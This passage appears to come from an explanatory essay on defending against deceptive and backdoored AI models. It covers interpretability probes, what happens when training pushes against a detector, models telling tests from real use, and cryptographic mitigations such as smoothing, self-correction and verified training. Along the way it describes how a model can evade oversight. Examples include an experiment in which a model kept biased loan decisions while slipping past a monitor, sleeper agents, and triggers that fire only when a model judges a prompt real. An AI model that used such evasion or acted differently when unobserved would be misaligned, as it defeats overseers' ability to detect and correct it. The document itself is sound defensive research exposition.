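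In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes" and praised them as simple, boring and effective. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. These views are compatible, since a probe that catches many cases can be worth running even if a clean result doesn't justify much confidence that a model is honest. This seems the most reasonable reading of the sleeper-agent results too.

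### Training against the detector

Developers who have a detector will be tempted to discard the models it flags, and any deceptive models that remain will be ones it misses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 trained models are deceptive, and that a probe flags 95% of the deceptive models and 1% of the honest ones. If the developers discard every flagged model, 5 deceptive models and 891 honest ones remain. The share of deceptive models falls from 10% to about 0.6%, but running the probe again would not help find the remaining five.

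The outcome is much worse if the training method always produces deceptive models. The developers would then retrain about 20 times on average before a model passed, and that model would be deceptive. Each failed attempt before a pass makes the pass weaker evidence that the model is not deceptive.

Putting the detector's score into the training objective would apply much more pressure. Gradient descent would then lower the score either by making the model honest or by moving the signal to where the probe doesn't measure it. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment with an outcome similar to the second, although its detector read text instead of activations. A model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned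 to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, so the decisions stayed biased but the summaries avoided the penalty.

Smith and colleagues suspect the model had acquired a reflex rather than a plan to fool the monitor. In one respect, that makes the example more worrying for the use of probes, because it suggests training can defeat a detector even when the model does not intend to.

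Developers could instead keep the detector out of training and use it only for checking. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that this could give methods that examine a model's internals a practical advantage. Companies work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly, so a deceptive model's answers might be polished and misleading. Its internals might be a better guide if nobody had trained them to look innocent. The advantage would shrink each time developers changed their training in response to the detector, but discarding a few models that it flags creates far less pressure to evade it than millions of gradient steps against it.

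### Conditions that testers cannot reproduce

A capable model might also defect only in circumstances that its overseers can't imitate. An extreme example is a model that defects only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody is known to have factored. A model that can tell a test from real use may not need such an unusual trigger.

Smith and colleagues tested how well some Google models could do this. They used prompts written by real users and prompts from MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a break-in. They asked the models whether they would be likely to meet each prompt in deployment. Most of the models judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than the real ones, and larger and newer models were generally the most sceptical. When asked for the most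 likely job of the person behind a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones.

The result suggests that a model's judgment that a prompt looks real could serve as a trigger that is common in deployment and hard to fake. Unlike the year in a sleeper agent's prompt, this trigger wouldn't be a single phrase that a tester could copy, and it would get harder to imitate as models got better at telling real prompts from tests. But no cryptography protects the distinction between real and test prompts, and testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Asking a model about a prompt's realism may also make it notice what it would otherwise have overlooked.

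A runtime detector avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to reproduce the condition in advance. But its designers still have to choose a direction and threshold beforehand, using examples from tests the model may have recognised as tests. If the internal signal of deception appears only when the model believes the situation is real, those examples won't contain it.

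## Protection that does not depend on detecting the backdoor

A customer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. Undetectability is a claim about the model as delivered, and the customer doesn't have to use it unchanged. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

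Backdoors that check the input for a cryptographic signature can survive further training, which is an obvious defence. Other defences change how the customer queries the model or how the supplier trains it.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence called smoothing. Instead of using the model's answer h(x), the customer adds random Gaussian noise t to the input many times and averages the answers:

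h̃(x) = average of h(x + t).

The noise has standard deviation σ in every entry of the input. If a trigger works only in a tiny region, most noisy copies land outside that region.

Suppose a bank's classifier looks only at the requested amount, in thousands of pounds. It answers 1 (approve) up to 10 and −1 (reject) above that, but a dishonest supplier has made it approve everything from 15.00 to 15.02 as well. An applicant who wants 15.05 asks for 15.01 instead and gets the loan. The bank then starts averaging with σ = 0.5:

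| Requested amount | Original answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 9.90 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 12.00 | −1 | −1.00 |
| 15.01 | 1 | −0.97 |
| 15.05 | −1 | −0.97 |

Only about 1.6% of the noisy copies of 15.01 land in the planted spike, so the average is negative and the bank rejects the application. With σ = 0.005, about 95% of the copies would land in the spike and the backdoor would still work.

For any model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

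|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.85 × ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

The noise must therefore be several times larger than the change that activates the trigger. The two averages must then be close, no matter how maliciously the supplier designed the model.

Smoothing increases the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of inputs and L limits how quickly the true answer changes as the inputs change. This bound is small only if the true answer changes slowly. Suppose the bank really had a scheme for loans between 14.9 and 15.1. Only about 16% of the noisy copies of 15.0 would fall in that range, so smoothing would remove this genuine exception as well as the planted one.

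The bank can measure this loss on held-out data, and the protection doesn't depend on any assumption about the true answers. The bank also doesn't need to compute the average exactly, because a thousand noisy copies are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 about 99% of the time, whatever the number of inputs. However, it does have to run the model a thousand times for each application.

Smoothing easily stops a plain signature backdoor, because changing any signed bit makes the signature invalid. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a supplier who knows the noise level σ can plan for smoothing by using a larger perturbation, and that a modified signature backdoor can tolerate noise much smaller than that perturbation.

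A supplier can also corrupt the entire neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that nearly all the noisy copies get the wrong answer. Ordinary testing would probably reveal this if the model has only one input variable, as in the loan example, but might miss it if there are many, because a neighbourhood can then be a tiny share of the whole space. In 100 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves less than 10⁻³⁰ of its volume.

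Smoothing is much less useful against the backdoors hidden in random weights. Random steps much shorter than the key scramble the Fourier-feature classifier's answers, so noise larger than the key would give nearly every application the same average. In the sparse-PCA example, random steps as long as the key turned "no" into "yes", so noise that large would cause the change the attacker wants. Smoothing doesn't address the backdoor in a compressing first layer, because that backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output.

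### Correcting an answer with answers to other questions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid corrupted neighbourhoods by querying the model far from the given input. They use random self-reducibility, a property a problem has when the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs.

Suppose the right answer for an input (a, b) is 3a + 5b, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. For (10, 20), this gives 130, which leaves 29. The supplier's model is right on most inputs but answers 90 on this one. The customer knows only that the true rule is linear, and can correct the answer as follows:

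1. Draw a random step, say (40, 7).
2. Query the model one step and two steps away from the input, at (50, 27) and (90, 34). It answers 83 and 36.
3. Follow the straight line back to the original input, which gives 2 × 83 − 36 = 130, or 29.

The customer never uses the model's answer for (10, 20). Because the step is random, each of the two queries is equally likely to be any input, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is the model's overall error rate. If that rate is at most one in six, both answers are right at least two times in three. The customer can repeat the procedure with new random steps and take the most common result. To defeat this, the supplier would have to corrupt so many inputs that a simple accuracy test would reveal the errors.

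*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this method for polynomials in general. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 queries along the line instead of two. The idea comes from research around 1990 on programs that correct their own errors.

Ordinary real-valued inputs are harder, because the queries must stay within the allowed range and look like typical inputs. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions and the customer wants the answer at its centre. If the queries were drawn evenly along a line from the centre to the surface, half of them would fall within half a radius of the centre. That region contains almost none of the ball's volume, so a supplier could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe how to choose points on a line through the input so that each point is distributed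 evenly over the ball's whole volume.

Those points are usually far from the input, so small errors grow when the customer extends the line back to it. For a linear function of n inputs, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of the clean one if the supplied model is accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. With 1,000 inputs, correcting a price to within £100 requires a model that is usually right to within half a penny. Polynomials of degree d require even more accuracy, since errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 16 million for a quadratic function of 1,000 inputs.

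The supplier can still choose where the corrected answer falls within the ±δ margin. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove this bias with a second method that also uses some trusted examples. This method assumes that any noise in the true answers is harmless. Individual answers can still vary.

### What the removal theorem guarantees

Each of these methods defines a distribution of clean models that depends only on the task. If the supplier's model is accurate enough on average, the method guarantees that the treated model will behave almost as if it came from that distribution, whatever else the supplier did. This doesn't restore the model the supplier had before adding a backdoor. The treated model may still make mistakes, but the supplier has almost no influence over which ones.

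The strongest version applies to some yes-or-no functions that combine parities of the input bits with different weights, where each weight is either zero or at least some minimum size. Suppose the minimum is 0.3. If the supplied model is accurate enough, each weight in it differs from the true weight by at most 0.1, so the parities in the true function have weights of at least 0.2 in the model and all others have weights of at most 0.1. An efficient search can therefore use the model to identify the parities in the true function. The customer then discards the model and estimates the weights of those parities again from trusted data, so nothing the supplier hid in the model affects the result.

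This is useful because finding the right parities from random examples alone can be very slow. For functions such as decision trees about log n questions deep, the known learning method takes about n^(log n) steps, which is 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, while removal takes only polynomial time. If removal were no faster than learning, the customer might as well train a new model.

The methods need only black-box access, so they apply whether the supplier hid the backdoor with signatures, patterned weights or obfuscation. The customer can check the model's accuracy with a few trusted examples, but must assume that the task has the right structure. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range, which is rarely true of real data.

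Some assumption about the function's structure is unavoidable. If the right answer to every input were an independent coin flip, the answers to other inputs would not help determine the one that mattered. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removal would then have almost no advantage over learning from fresh examples. ARC's obfuscated construction uses a function of nearly this kind, since its outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

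Their setting reverses two of ARC's assumptions. In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs, and the trigger is drawn at random. Here, the distribution arises naturally, and the attacker may choose the input. This seems closer to the bank's situation. It is less clear which setting better describes a deceptive model, since nobody chose its training data maliciously and its trigger is not random either.

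### When mitigation works and detection does not

A method that corrects a classifier's answers can also be used for runtime detection. The customer can compare the corrected answer with the model's own answer and flag the input if they differ, although this also flags ordinary mistakes. Runtime detection doesn't contradict the theorems on static detection, because a customer who has never received a trigger would almost never see a suspicious difference.

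Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study this relationship for attackers who send misleading inputs to a model. They show that detecting such inputs and mitigating them are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Comparing outputs does not reveal an attack in that task, because two different outputs can both be correct.

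In the revised paper *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study when an attacker with more computing power can fool every defender in a class. If the attacker's resources are about the square of the defender's, every learnable classification task has either such an attack or a defence. Generative tasks with a smaller gap can have neither. They also prove that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than one who must publish a fixed model in advance.

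These results concern attacks made through the inputs to a model that the defender trained, not backdoors planted by a dishonest supplier. The generative task is also specially constructed, so the proof does not show how to protect an ordinary language model. It does show that a defender can sometimes stop an attack it cannot detect, even when the model's outputs are more complicated than yes or no.

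### Controlling the training process

A customer could also try to prevent the supplier from planting a backdoor. In verified training, the supplier provides a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the training. But the proof wouldn't rule out the backdoors in random weights unless it also covered the random numbers.

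Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer could supply the random numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together. Joint generation works as long as at least one server is honest. Suppose the bank draws the bits 0110 and the supplier draws 1100. They combine them by writing 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1010. The result is random if the bank's bits are random and the supplier chose its own without knowing them. Both sides therefore exchange cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, and open them only after the exchange.

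Honest random numbers and a proof of training would together rule out all the provably undetectable backdoors. The supplier could no longer use the patterned weights, and adding a signature-checker would depart from the agreed algorithm. If the algorithm included obfuscation, the proof would also have to show that the supplier obfuscated the honestly trained circuit without changing it first.

The proof would not rule out Anthropic's sleeper agents, which came from ordinary fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. A supplier could truthfully prove that it had trained such a model correctly on those examples. Alam and Saalmann point out more generally that cryptography can force a supplier to follow a procedure but cannot stop it from using poisoned data. A customer with private data can use secure two-party computation, which lets both sides train a model together without showing each other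 their inputs, but the supplier could still poison any data it contributes.

Verified training also suits only customers who specify the algorithm themselves and buy just computing power, but many customers want the supplier's expertise in choosing the algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Alam and Saalmann say researchers still have to make these methods efficient enough for large models.

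### What a training record could add

Someone who has the record of a model's training may not need a proof from anyone else. ARC suggests, but has not proved, that the record might reveal deception hidden in the finished model.

The known constructions show why this is plausible. A full record of how the supplier drew the Fourier-feature weights would contain the backdoor key. A record of how the supplier built the signature backdoor would contain the signing key, and a record of how it obfuscated a model would contain the original program.

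A record of ordinary training contains the data, the random numbers and saved copies of the model at different stages, but nobody knows whether it contains anything as useful as a key. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning give some evidence that earlier copies help, because the automated investigator did much better when it could compare each model with its original. But this comparison became much less informative when the researchers diluted the training data.

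ARC also proposes versions of its game that limit the attacker's computing power or require the original function to be learned from a dataset. Both changes would make the attacker more like gradient descent, which has a fixed amount of compute and cannot produce arbitrary functions.

### Deception that depends on meaning

None of these defences carries over easily to a language model that deceives because of what a prompt means. Smoothing would need a substitute for numerical noise, such as rewording the prompt. Rewording might disrupt a trigger that depends on an exact phrase. But if a model defects because the prompt contains evidence that the model is in real use, every faithful rewording will keep that evidence. The prompt's whole neighbourhood is then corrupted, even if nobody planned to defeat smoothing. The answers would also be hard to average, since two programs that do the same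 job may share almost no code.

Oblivious removal would be a better match if language had the necessary structure. The customer would turn one important request into many unrelated-looking ones, each typical of the prompts used in testing, and combine the answers. No single prompt would indicate to a deceptive model that it was in real use, so it would have no occasion to defect. But it is hard to see how answers to random requests could be combined into, say, a secure program for a particular company. As of April 2026, Alam and Saalmann list it as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

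Splitting a large job into smaller ones is not enough. A customer who asks for a program one function at a time may still reveal what the program is for. The theorem requires each query to look like a random draw from the inputs on which the customer measured the model's accuracy, and pieces of one real project don't meet that condition.

Verified training applies to language models in principle, since it can prove facts about any computation, but it wouldn't rule out deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model would come from running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data with honest random numbers, so its proof of training would be valid. Developers could instead look for signs of deception in the training record, which they already have. This doesn't require triggers to be small or inputs to be numerical, but developers lack a method for doing it that works even when examining the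 finished model reveals nothing.
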